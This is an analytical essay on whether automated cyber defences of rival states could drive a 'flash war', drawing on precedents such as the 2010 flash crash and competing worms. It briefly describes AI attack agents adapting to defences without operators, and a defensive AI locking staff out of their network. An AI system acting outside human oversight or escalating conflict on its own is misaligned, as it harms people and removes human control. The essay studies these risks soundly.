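# Runaway interactions between automated programs as precedents for rapid cyber escalation

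## What a runaway interaction is, and why it is compared with cyber conflict

A runaway interaction occurs when automated programs, acting on each other or on a shared system, produce growing effects that none of their owners intended. Such interactions have disrupted prices, markets and computer networks. They are compared with cyber conflict because the automated cyber defences of two states, each reacting to the other, could drive both into a conflict that neither government ordered.

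Nobody has publicly documented a conflict of that kind, so the argument relies on precedents from elsewhere. In April 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, to about $23.7 million. On 6 May 2010 trading programs deepened a crash in which American share indices lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. In 2003 a program called Welchia spread across the internet to remove another program, Blaster, and disrupted networks while doing so. From 2016 onwards the programs Mirai, Hajime and BrickerBot competed for the same poorly secured household devices, such as cameras and routers.

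Runaway interactions are compared with cyber conflict because in both, automated systems can react to each other without waiting for a person. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* describes the book price and the 2010 crash, then presents a hypothetical conflict between two countries. Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and automatically attack A's systems, A's defences automatically strike back, and the exchange grows. The essay calls the extreme outcome a "flash war". A broader term is flash escalation, meaning a conflict that grows more severe through automated actions faster than people can judge and stop it. According to the essay, such counterattacks were not American policy at the time and were not expected to become so.

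### Feedback loops and gain

In a runaway interaction, every program may do exactly what its owner wrote it to do, and the problem arises from how the programs interact. This differs from a malfunction in a single system, such as the false alarm that the defence analyst Scharre (2016) recounts in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, because its satellites had been misled by sunlight reflecting off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false.

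The combination usually forms a feedback loop, in which one program's output changes another's behaviour, which in turn changes the first program's input. A familiar example is a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a faint noise, the amplifier makes it louder, and the loudspeaker sends it back to the microphone. The cycle repeats until the noise becomes a loud howl.

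The loop's gain is the factor by which one full round multiplies a disturbance. The noise grows if the gain is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. With a gain of 1.2, a disturbance of size 10 grows to 12 after one round and about 62 after ten. With a gain of 0.8, it shrinks to 8 after one round and about 1 after ten. When two programs each react in proportion to what they receive, the loop's gain is the product of their two factors. A program that responds with only 0.9 times what it receives therefore won't stop the growth if the other responds with 1.3 times, because the loop's gain is still 1.17.

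Gain measures growth per round, so the time the owners have to intervene also depends on how long a round takes. At a gain of 1.2, a disturbance doubles in about four rounds, which is about four days if a round takes a day but less than half a second if a round takes a tenth of a second. Every real loop eventually stops growing because something runs out or somebody intervenes, and the harm depends largely on how late that happens.

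### Worms, active defence and escalation

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a user's help. A counter-worm, such as Welchia, is a worm written to remove another worm or close the security hole it uses. A botnet is a large set of infected devices that one operator controls and can order to act all at once, for example to flood a website with traffic.

State cyber defence is harder to define. Lachow notes in *Active Cyber Defense* that "active cyber defence" has no commonly accepted definition. An account from the Carnegie Endowment (2018) applies "active defense" to a spectrum that runs from firewalls and encryption, at the passive end, to hacking back, which means cutting off the hacker's access to a server or doing damage in return. In between are measures such as a beacon attached to data, which reports where the data has gone after a thief copies it,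 and "white hat" ransomware, which encrypts stolen data on the attacker's own computer. A task force at George Washington University defined the term more narrowly, in a definition that appears in Lawfare's *GW Center for Cyber and Homeland Security Releases New Report*. The task force placed active defence between passive defence and offence, counted sanctions and indictments among its tools, and warned readers not to use the term as a synonym for hacking back.

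Whether a loop could form between states depends mainly on whether a defence acts on someone else's machines. A program that disables a foreign server gives the other side's programs much more to react to than one that blocks traffic at its own border. Active cyber defence is therefore usefully defined broadly, as defence that goes beyond blocking attacks and cleaning one's own systems, up to and including action on the attacker's systems.

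Escalation has a more settled meaning. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, defines it as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. Because the thresholds depend on what participants think, two defensive programs could exchange a thousand times more hostile traffic than an hour earlier without escalation if neither government cared. A single intrusion into the wrong network, however, could be a grave escalation. Escalation can also be gradual. The American campaign against Japanese shipping in the Second World War was nearly insignificant at first and eventually ruined Japan's economy, though no single action changed the terms of the war. An automated exchange made up of many small reactions could escalate in the same way.

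*Dangerous Thresholds* distinguishes three kinds of escalation. In deliberate escalation, a combatant raises the stakes to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. In inadvertent escalation, a combatant acts on purpose but does not realise that the enemy will see the act as escalatory. Accidental escalation results from mistakes, such as bombing the wrong target, or from leaders' failure to set proper rules for their forces. Automated defence does not fit neatly into any of these. A government that sets a program to disable any server attacking its networks chooses the rule but not the particular server, which may matter a great deal to the other side. This looks most like inadvertent escalation, with the decision made months before the act. The study also repeats an old maxim that people escalate, not weapons, but adds that technology that lets a force fight faster also lets it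 cross thresholds faster.

### Three arrangements

In the simplest case, two programs react to each other, each using the other's last move to determine its own. The booksellers' programs worked this way, as do the defences of Country A and Country B in the Defense One scenario. Anyone who can see both programs' rules can work out the gain, but each owner usually sees only one.

Many programs can also react to one shared signal, such as a market price, without any information about each other. Each program's trades move the price that all the others read. The gain then depends on how many programs react in the same direction at the same moment, which no single owner can observe. The 2010 crash was an interaction of this kind. Scharre adds that competition makes surprises more likely, because rivals have good reason to keep their algorithms secret, since outsiders can exploit a program whose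 behaviour they can predict.

In the remaining arrangement, programs compete for the same machines. One program deletes another or closes the security hole the other would have used. Welchia and Blaster are one example, and the three programs on household devices are another. There may be no feedback loop in these cases. A worm can run the same fixed routine on every computer it reaches, whatever its rival does, and it multiplies by copying itself even where it has no rival. Its growth is therefore weak evidence that each program's activity increased the other's. The harm can still be serious, and much of it falls on people who own the machines or share the network but have no part in the contest.

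### Tight coupling and normal accidents

A growing loop is most dangerous when nobody can interrupt it in time. The sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled if a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia article on his theory, lists four signs of tight coupling: the process cannot wait, its steps must come in a fixed order, only one method leads to the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A loosely coupled system tolerates delay and substitution.

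Perrow's second property is complexity, meaning that the parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. A system can have either property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails everyone understands what has happened, even if nobody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or withdraw a mistaken decision. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

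Perrow's model case was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, which Scharre retells. A seal in the cooling system leaked, and moisture from the leak got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but they depended on a valve that someone had left closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed the mistake. As the reactor overheated, an automatic safeguard stopped the nuclear reaction, but the core kept producing heat. A relief valve opened to let out pressure and then stuck open, and its indicator also failed. At that point the accident was 13 seconds old. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes, and some of what they did in the meantime made matters worse.

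Any one of these failures would have been easy to handle alone. Perrow concluded that small failures in a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually combine in a way that defeats the safeguards. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. Both properties are necessary. The encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents* explains that even an unexpected combination of failures does not produce a normal accident if people have enough time to solve the problem. Its example of a dangerous pair is one failure that starts a fire and another that silences the fire alarm.

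Perrow also saw a dilemma in controlling systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole, but complexity requires local control, because only the operators nearest the trouble can make sense of it. He doubted that one system could have both. A government faces much the same choice when it decides how much authority to give its cyber defenders in advance.

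Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons. He says the damage a failing system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how much time passes before a person can correct it. He adds that military systems, unlike Perrow's power plants, face an enemy who is looking for ways to make them fail.

Perrow's theory fits runaway interactions only in part, because he wrote about failures and the programs in a runaway interaction may all be working properly. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) note that accidents can also arise when sound components interact unsafely. They also consider Perrow too pessimistic. In their view, he treated redundancy as the only engineering remedy and rightly objected that backup devices add complexity, but engineers can instead simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Their example is air traffic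 control, which divides the sky into sectors that barely interact and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Their objection is strong where a single designer has authority over the whole system, but two rival states have no common designer, and each can loosen the coupling only in its own systems.

At the turn of the year 2000, many computers failed to handle the new date despite extensive repairs beforehand, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow took this as evidence that the world is less tightly coupled than many people had thought. He suggested that his normal-accident theory suits single, hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely linked to one another. Whether the networks of two hostile states form one tightly coupled system or two loosely linked ones is an empirical question that the theory cannot settle.

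### Four questions for each case

The four cases differ so much that a common set of questions helps in comparing them.

1. Did each program react to the other's output?
2. Did each reaction enlarge the next?
3. How long did people have to intervene?
4. What ended it, and did the harm last?

If the answer to the opening question is no, there was no feedback loop between the programs. A situation can still worsen quickly without one. Germany's turn to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, which *Dangerous Thresholds* cites, was a one-sided step that its leaders hoped would bring no matching response. The question about enlargement concerns gain. Two programs may react to each other indefinitely and still settle down if each round is smaller than the last. The time for intervention is Scharre's interval between failure and correction, and it must include the time people need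 to understand what they are seeing. At Three Mile Island, the operators reacted within seconds but needed more than two hours to find the stuck valve.

How a runaway interaction ends matters because these cases serve as warnings about war. A loop that ends only when the damage is complete is a grimmer precedent than one that stops by itself or that an outside authority can halt and reverse.

### Why famous failures can mislead

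All four cases are known because something went wrong, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Perrow describes the same fault in accident investigations. If investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B. Nobody checks the plants that had A and B but no accident, so investigators may miss a third condition, C, that the disaster also depended on. Perrow also argues that catastrophes are rare because many conditions must coincide to produce one, as in the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Hundreds of chemical plants had the potential for such a catastrophe for decades, but it happened only at Bhopal. The US government later counted 17 releases with the same potential in the United States over 20 years, but the other conditions of the Bhopal disaster were not present in any of them.

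How alarming a failure looks also depends on whether it is counted per engagement or per opportunity for error, though both rates are correct. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre reports that there were 11 Patriot engagements in all, so 18 per cent of them hit friendly aircraft, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties with 60 batteries in the field, which created possibly millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Measured against those opportunities, the error was extremely rare.

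The four cases have no such denominator. Pricing programs run alongside their competitors' programs every day, and a pair that settles on a sensible price makes no news. The cases can show that a mechanism exists and what conditions it needed, but not how likely it is to happen again. The public record could also make runaway interactions look rarer than they are. Governments rarely publish what their cyber defences do, so if two of these systems had once begun to escalate in response to each other and an operator had cut the connection in time, outsiders might never have heard of it.

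## The view that rival defences could set each other off

In an April 2015 essay for Defense One, Velez-Green (2015) argued that two governments' cyber defences could draw them into a conflict that neither chose, even if both defences worked properly. He was then a research intern at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, where he studied how autonomous weapons affect stability between rival states. A United Nations meeting in Geneva on such weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each one, prompted the essay.

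Most of the essay is about weapons in general, but he thought the danger of machines outpacing people was "especially acute" in cyber conflict, for two reasons. Governments and companies were investing in active cyber defences, some of which could strike back at an intruder. Cyber operations also move so fast that attackers and defenders have to automate much of what they do.

The essay's term "flash war" plays on "flash crash", the usual name for the 2010 market collapse. The essay uses the term first for autonomous weapons that set each other off, and then for an exchange between the cyber defences of two countries.

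### The 2015 scenario

In the scenario of Country A and Country B, the only human decision is the initial theft of information, which need not damage anything. B's counterattack is the first automated step, and it turns the theft into an exchange of attacks. Once A's defences counterattack too, each side's attacks trigger the other's.

Two programs that only answered each attack with an equal one would keep fighting without escalating, so the essay also offers two explanations for why the exchange would grow. The first is what it calls automatic redlines, thresholds at which a defence extends its retaliation to networks it had previously left alone. A rising volume of attacks could trigger them. The second is that the fighting could spread without any such rule, as attacks disable some networks and new ones come online to retaliate.

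How soon a redline trips depends on what it measures. Suppose every strike and every reply hits ten machines. A rule that widens the targets once the other side has hit 100 machines in total will trip after ten strikes, even though the exchange has not intensified, while one that requires 50 hits in a single strike will never trip. But if each reply is 20 per cent larger than the strike before it, the ninth reply hits about 52 machines and trips that rule too. An engineer could therefore write a cautious-looking threshold that turns a steady exchange into a growing one.

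The spread to fresh networks is a less convincing source of growth, because a network that an attack has disabled cannot retaliate. The exchange would spread this way only if replacements came online faster than the attacks disabled existing networks.

The essay proposes a "human circuit breaker", a person whose approval the system needs before it acts. To show the value of human judgement, Defense One contrasts Petrov's handling of the false missile alarm with the trading programs of 2010, which interacted too quickly for anyone to intervene in that way. The essay admits that people also make terrible mistakes, as when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. A person can at least keep one tragedy from turning into many. Petrov, though, had minutes to think. A person who had to approve every counterattack would protect B mainly by slowing it down, and even someone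 who stepped in early might hesitate to stop before the other side did, for fear of leaving the country exposed.

The essay describes retaliatory hacking as technically feasible but extremely difficult. It also concedes that such counterattacks were not American policy, so the United States did not match Country B in 2015. For the scenario to happen, either American policy would have to change or two other states would have to build defences of this kind.

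### Competition in speed

If slowness protects both sides, a government needs a strong reason to give it up. In a 2016 report on autonomous weapons, also from CNAS, Scharre argues that competition between militaries provides one. He writes that at least 30 countries already had air and missile defences with modes that fire without waiting for approval, because a large salvo could overwhelm human operators. An enemy's autonomous weapons could speed up the fighting further and make such modes attractive in more situations. The report deals with physical weapons, and Scharre adds that in many cases a person could still approve targets with little delay.

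Scharre extended the argument to cyberweapons in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), written for *Foreign Policy*. Militaries were racing to make cyberweapons, drones and missiles more autonomous because whoever reacts faster has an advantage. He also borrowed the idea of a "battlefield singularity" from Chinese military academics, who use it for a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. He warned that accidents could then make conflicts spiral out of control, and that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that regulators have installed in stock markets.

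His fullest account is a long podcast interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which CNAS announced on 17 December 2025 under the title *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War*. Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, says that senior American officers want people to keep control, but that what works in battle will eventually decide whether they do. He quotes Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators, and their decisions are bad, but they're faster". A military might then hand decisions to machines it does not trust, just to keep up.

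Scharre expects militaries to take decades, perhaps 30 or 40 years, to cede control to machines in physical warfare, because missiles and armies take time to move. He told 80,000 Hours that attackers and defenders in cyberspace would have to do so much sooner, since software already operates on networks and the tempo is closer to that of financial trading. He said Russian cyberattacks have in some cases taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure within seconds. A conflict in cyberspace could unfold in minutes, whereas an exchange of missiles might take several hours.

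Trading is a better comparison for cyber conflict than for war with tanks or aircraft. A slow trading firm loses money every day and soon learns that it is slow, but an army may go decades without a major war to test its methods. States probe each other's networks in peacetime, so a cyber defender gets frequent evidence of whether it is fast enough. But that evidence mostly gives defenders a reason to block attacks quickly. Closing a hole within a second may save a defender's data, while the benefit of striking the intruder's server within a second rather than the next morning is less obvious. Competition in speed is therefore a good reason to expect automatic defence, but a weaker reason to expect automatic retaliation.

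### Many copies with the same flaw

Scharre also argues that thousands of copies of a program can make the same error at the same moment, which thousands of soldiers would almost never do because people in the same situation make different mistakes. Scharre concludes that a military has to consider the damage that all its weapons of one type could do if they failed together, even when any single failure is unlikely.

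His report includes an example that did not involve combat. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighter jets lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the International Date Line, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed what the software would do at the line, even though everyone knew where it was.

In the first of the 2003 Patriot shootings, the system mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. A human operator accepted the identification and approved the shot, which killed the crew. But according to Scharre, people kept the error from being repeated across the battlefield, because they could stop the batteries once they saw something was wrong.

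A state could easily run the same defensive software on many thousands of machines. If that software misclassified a harmless event as an attack and was authorised to strike back, every copy that encountered the event could do so at once. The other side would see what looked like a planned offensive. A shared flaw could also make every copy miss a real attack, in which case nothing would escalate. Many identical failures could start an exchange, or make one reply far larger than anyone intended, but they do not create a feedback loop by themselves. The exchange would continue only if the rival's programs responded.

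### Testing without the enemy

The remaining argument is that neither side can test how the two defences would interact. A military can test its own defence against recorded attacks and its best guess at the enemy's software, but not against the software itself. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre says that even when systems do well in testing, "we don't know how our systems might interact with the enemy." He contrasts this with self-driving cars, which engineers can test on real roads against the clear standard of avoiding accidents. Military planners have no equivalent test in peacetime, and he thinks they should expect their systems to do worse in war than in tests.

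Two rival defences that nobody has tested together might damp each other's reactions rather than amplify them, so not knowing how the other side's defence behaves is a reason for caution but not evidence of danger. This lack of knowledge matters because a government would have trouble showing that its own defence was safe to switch on, however careful its engineers had been.

People can also apply vague instructions sensibly to situations that nobody foresaw, which is harder for programs. A commander, Scharre says, can tell a soldier, "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war." He is less sure that an AI system would understand the consequences as a soldier would, though he allows that it might. A fixed rule requires someone to turn "don't start a war" into a number, such as the volume of traffic that trips a redline, months before the crisis.

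Scharre also worries that when one side's system does something surprising, the other side won't know whether the action was deliberate. This is dangerous even if no second program responds, because a minister who mistakes an automatic counterattack for a deliberate one could personally order the next step.

### Five premises

Reduced to its parts, the view depends on five premises:

1. Each state's defence responds to an attack automatically.
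2. The response reaches the other state's systems.
3. The other state's programs detect the response and answer it.
4. Each answer is at least as large as the one before.
5. Nobody stops the exchange in time.

If any premise fails, the process slows to the pace of human decisions, stops or fades away. Premise 4 is slightly too weak, because an exchange of equal blows continues without growing. At least some responses have to be larger than the attacks they answer, and the redlines in the 2015 scenario provide for that. Premise 3 is easy to overlook. If B struck back quietly, for instance by deleting the stolen files from A's server, A's programs might never notice, and the exchange would end after one reply.

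Scharre's arguments support some of the premises much better than others. Competition in speed makes automatic responses more likely and leaves less time to stop them. A flaw shared by many copies of a program could make one response far larger than the last. Without joint testing, neither government can rule out in advance that the responses will grow. But these arguments don't show that states will let their programs act inside foreign networks, which is premise 2, and the Defense One concession about American policy counts directly against it.

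The premises also all have to be true together. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the probability of this would be about 3 per cent. But they are probably not independent. A government that lets its defence attack foreign servers without approval has decided that speed matters more than restraint, and it has given its rival a reason to do the same. Once premises 1 and 2 are true of both states, premise 3 becomes much more likely. The essay claims only that unintended escalation is "a real possibility". That claim is justified as long as none of the premises can be ruled out.

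### Additions in 2025 and 2026

When the 80,000 Hours interviewer asked Scharre how cyber capabilities might cause escalation between major states, his main fear was malicious software that adapts by itself. He still used the phrase "flash war" in the interview, but he did not describe two defences retaliating against each other. Conficker, a worm that spread widely across the internet, had several variants, all designed by people. A future worm might produce its own variants while defenders were still fighting the previous one.

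He also suggested that attackers would use such unpredictable software more freely than defenders. An attacker breaking into a server may not care much what else the program does, but a defender has to run it on its own network, where it might treat the staff as the weak point and lock them out. If he is right, defenders will be wary of unpredictable automation in their own networks, which makes premise 1 less likely, at least for defences built on such software. Scharre also said that history offers no real examples of accidental wars, although it has many of miscalculation. He doubted that a collision between two countries' drones would lead to full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse.

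In *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, a paper for a 2026 European conference on cyber warfare, Wilson and Donnelly use the term "flash wars" for conflicts that move too fast for human oversight. They recommend safeguards including "algorithmic circuit breakers". They also describe attack and defence programs that adjust to each other. When a defence blocks an AI attack agent, the agent uses the failure to change its method and tries again without waiting for an operator. The defender has a "self-healing" network, which cuts off the infected section, reverses unauthorised changes and repairs the weakness that let the intruder in.

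Such a pair could form a feedback loop without any counterattack, because each repair changes what the attacker tries next, and each new attempt calls for another repair. The loop would not depend on premise 2, since the whole contest takes place inside the victim's network. It could still do serious harm there. Wilson and Donnelly warn that a defensive AI might overreact to harmless events, or that an attacker might corrupt its data, and that failures could then cascade through the system it is supposed to protect. But the attacking state's own defences would have nothing to respond to. The contest could make one intrusion much worse, perhaps bad enough for the victim's government to retaliate, but retaliation would be a separate decision.

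Wilson and Donnelly are inconsistent about how much of this is already possible. They write that AI agents can currently learn from, escalate against and counter one another, but also that fully autonomous cyber warfare between AI systems is not a current capability. Their more detailed list of capabilities fits the second statement better. They list automated intrusion detection, automatic patching or quarantine, and self-adapting malware as existing, and place fully autonomous offensive systems and agents that escalate without human oversight in the future. The existing defensive tools they list all work inside the defender's own network, and none of them counterattacks.

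## The view that state cyber conflict lacks what drove these cases

A bookseller's program can change its own price and a trading program can send another order at any moment, without first having to break into anything. Sceptics of flash escalation argue that state cyber conflict lacks this permanent access, so an automated defence programmed to strike back would usually have no attack ready to launch.

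Borghard and Lonergan (2019) argue in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* that cyber operations are poor tools for escalating. They use this to explain why rivals have so far exchanged only limited attacks, although many officers and scholars believe cyberspace is prone to escalation. Their argument concerns attacks that people plan, but several of the obstacles they describe would also hinder a program that retaliates automatically.

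### A counterattack needs a way in

Most cyberattacks exploit a flaw to get inside a network and then run code that does the damage. The code may run in a fraction of a second, but finding the way in takes longer. Borghard and Lonergan cite an assessment by planners at US Cyber Command in 2009–10 that finding and fixing a target made up the first 90 per cent of the work, whether the purpose was reconnaissance, defence or attack. They also cite an estimate that the ratio of intelligence work to the operation itself is perhaps 100 to 1.

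The most important targets are usually the hardest to reach. Power stations and some military systems run customised software on networks with no connection to the internet, so an attacker may need an agent on site or a component tampered with before delivery. Cyberweapons are also less interchangeable than bombs. The same bomb can hit a hangar or a factory, but malicious code that stops one computer may do nothing to another with a newer update. Stuxnet, the American-Israeli program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, infected computers around the world but destroyed equipment only at the Natanz plant.

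This is an argument against premise 2 of the opposing view, that the response reaches the other state's systems. In the 2015 scenario, Country B could seriously damage only systems it had already entered or knew how to enter.

Tracing the intrusion may also lead to the wrong country. Before a 2015 blackout in Ukraine, the Russian hacker group Sandworm sent phishing emails from a compromised server at a Portuguese university (Maschmeyer 2021, *The Subversive Trilemma*). A program that automatically disabled the source would have disabled the university's server, and Russia's defences would have had no attack to respond to.

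Borghard and Lonergan make an exception for floods of traffic from a botnet, which need no access to the target itself. Two automated defences with botnets could therefore flood each other without further preparation. Such floods block the use of systems rather than destroy them, and service usually returns when the traffic stops. The need for access makes an immediate exchange of serious attacks unlikely between unprepared states, but it does not prevent an automatic exchange of lesser ones.

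### Access prepared in advance

However, Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, write that states routinely plant capabilities in each other's systems well before any hostilities. Borghard and Lonergan accept this and mention Russian malware that, according to 2018 reports, investigators found in American infrastructure. But they reply that the victim may discover such footholds before a crisis, and that even undiscovered ones are hard to maintain through repeated attacks. Each attack can show the defender how the intruder got in, and the defender can then close the hole.

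General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that his command's tools rarely lasted six months, while a guided bomb might remain usable for 5, 10 or 15 years. Borghard and Lonergan therefore expect pauses in any exchange, as both sides look for new ways in. During these pauses, leaders could cool down, explain their intentions and consider other responses. If so, the replies would not keep growing (premise 4) and someone would have time to stop them (premise 5).

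But the pauses might come too late. Suppose each of two states has 100 prepared footholds in the other's networks, and each automatic reply uses up twice as many as the strike before it. The strikes use 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 footholds. The next would need 128, but the state whose turn it is has only 58 left, so the exchange stops after seven strikes, with 127 footholds used. If the replies come a tenth of a second apart, this takes less than a second. Perishable access limits the size of the exchange, but the pause for thought begins only when too little access is left for the next reply.

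A government might also refuse to let a program use its best access to a rival's networks. The access needed for an attack is often a source of intelligence too, and an attack is likely to reveal it. A state that had spent years getting into a rival's military network would have good reason not to let a program sacrifice that access in response to a routine theft. This counts against premise 1, automatic response, at least for the most damaging responses. Borghard and Lonergan concede that leaders may sacrifice access when the stakes are high enough.

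### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer argues that hackers must trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation has an effect after it starts. Intensity is how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches. Control is how much influence hackers have over the target system and over what happens as a result. Hackers work inside systems that other people designed, and they usually fail if the victim notices them too early. If they hurry, they have less time to study the system and make more mistakes. If they widen the attack, it is more likely to be discovered. To gain more control, they have to study the system more or attack fewer targets. Improving one of the three therefore tends to worsen the other two, and improving two tends to worsen the third doubly. Stuxnet combined intensity with careful control, and took five years to develop.

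He tests the theory on five operations against Ukraine by Russian-sponsored hackers. Researchers attribute all but the earliest to Sandworm, which they link to Russian military intelligence.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Computers disrupted for up to 20 hours; service restored before the vote |
| Western power grid, 2015 | 19 months | About 230,000 people without power for up to six hours |
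| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Power restored after 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | An estimated 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine; victims in 65 countries |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets affected; encryption reversible |

The hackers who targeted Ukraine's election commission in 2014 had to work quickly because Ukraine called the election unexpectedly, and they overlooked the commission's backups. In Kyiv, Sandworm failed to notice that the control equipment reversed network addresses, so some of its commands made no sense. NotPetya reached its victims through an update to popular Ukrainian accounting software and then spread by itself, even to the Russian state oil company Rosneft. For BadRabbit, the hackers reused much of the same code but removed the automatic spreading, and the attack had little effect.

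The theory implies that an instant counterattack would usually be weak or unpredictable. Even the fastest of the five operations took about two months to prepare. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that this low estimate of what cyber operations can achieve ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, answered that the operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. That would apply to a counterattack meant to stop an attack already under way, which is a very urgent goal.

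However, Maschmeyer measures how useful an operation is to the attacker, not how dangerous it is. He counts NotPetya's enormous spread as a loss of control that reduced its value to Russia, but a loss of control is what one would expect in a runaway interaction. A weapon too erratic to serve any policy can still start a crisis if a government releases it in haste. A review of his later book in Lawfare similarly concludes that cyber operations sometimes carry a greater risk of escalation than older methods of subversion.

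Five operations in one conflict are also a small sample, and the results are open to interpretation. The longest preparation led to the shorter of the two blackouts, though more time should have given the hackers more control. Maschmeyer attributes this to Sandworm's greater ambition in Kyiv, where it used malware that could have caused lasting physical damage. That is plausible, but if an operation can count as intense because of damage it never did, the theory becomes harder to refute.

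### Restraint by people

States often choose not to respond to an intrusion, or respond by other means. A survey of incidents between 2000 and 2014 by Valeriano and colleagues, which Borghard and Lonergan cite, found that rivals tended to respond only to minor incidents, usually at about the same level of severity. Cyber operations can also give leaders an alternative to force, which Healey and Jervis call "pressure release". In June 2019, after Iran had attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled airstrikes that might have caused 150 casualties. He allowed a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond violently.

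If the victim does not retaliate, the exchange ends, contrary to premise 3. But people ran the operations on record and decided when not to retaliate. Programs that always retaliated in kind would continue until somebody stopped them.

The technical limits are more likely to survive automation than the political restraint. A patched vulnerability stops a program as surely as it stops a human hacker, and neither can attack an isolated network without a route into it. Patience, fear of the consequences and a wish to protect intelligence sources restrain a program only if its owners have built them into its rules. The doubters' case is therefore stronger for serious attacks on well-protected systems than for attacks that need little preparation.

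### What changes in a crisis

Healey and Jervis, who usually count themselves among the pessimists, accept that cyber operations relieve pressure in quiet times. They expect the opposite in an acute crisis, when war already looks likely. States would then use their stockpiled capabilities, accept more uncertainty about the results and care less about what they gave away. Jim Miller, a former senior Pentagon official whom they quote, calls the incentives to start a conflict with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "enormous".

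The fact that access can be lost thus supports both sides of the debate. Leaders who expect peace have a reason to save a foothold, because they would lose it by using it, while those who expect war within days have a reason to use it before the enemy finds it. Borghard and Lonergan acknowledge that this second incentive exists when the stakes are high. They also warn that a state determined to escalate may turn to conventional force if it lacks a suitable cyber option.

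The escalation that Healey and Jervis document is much slower than a flash war. They note that the central US cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, while other states built commands of their own and attacks became bolder. If this is a feedback loop, one round takes years. They also consider it unnecessary to show that each incident was a response to an earlier one, since a steady trend is enough for their purpose. Showing a runaway interaction would require evidence that programs were reacting to each other. Their evidence is mainly about how governments might behave in a crisis, and less about how automated defences would interact.

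The wider question of whether cyber capabilities are escalatory remains open. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, described it as one of the most debated in the field.

### Accidents without retaliation

An intermediate view is that automation will cause accidents but that they will seldom lead to retaliation. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, supports the first claim in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He warns that technological superiority is not the same as security, and that complex, opaque and interactive technologies should be expected to produce "accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage". His forecast is about the technology, so the claim that victims will seldom retaliate needs separate evidence.

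The NotPetya attack of June 2017 provides some evidence for this view. Borghard and Lonergan report that the shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx each lost about $300 million, and that estimates of the total damage reached $10 billion. The United States and several allies condemned Russia for the attack, American sanctions followed in March 2018, and the US Justice Department charged six Russian officers in October 2020. These responses were serious, but they came months or years later and gave Russia's defensive programs nothing to react to.

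Some retaliation may have stayed secret. Healey and Jervis warn that very few people know which attacks a country is suffering, which it is carrying out, and how the two are connected. NotPetya also happened when the United States and Russia were not on the brink of war. The same accident during a military standoff could look like the start of an attack.

The danger of an accident also depends on where it happens. If a program strayed into the networks that control a state's nuclear weapons or warn it of a missile attack, the state might conclude that its enemy was preparing a first strike. People would probably still decide how to respond, so the result would not be a flash war, but a small automated exchange could make an ordinary war more likely. The intermediate view is most convincing for accidents that damage commerce in peacetime, and much less convincing for accidents that appear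 to threaten a state's ability to defend itself.

### When faster decisions matter

Another objection to the flash-war argument is that faster decisions make a fight much faster only if deciding was the slowest step. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. If an official needs five minutes to decide on a reply, automating the decision shortens one round from about 35 minutes to 30. A government whose forces would survive the strike also gains little by answering before it has checked whether the warning is real, and acting on a false alarm could be catastrophic.

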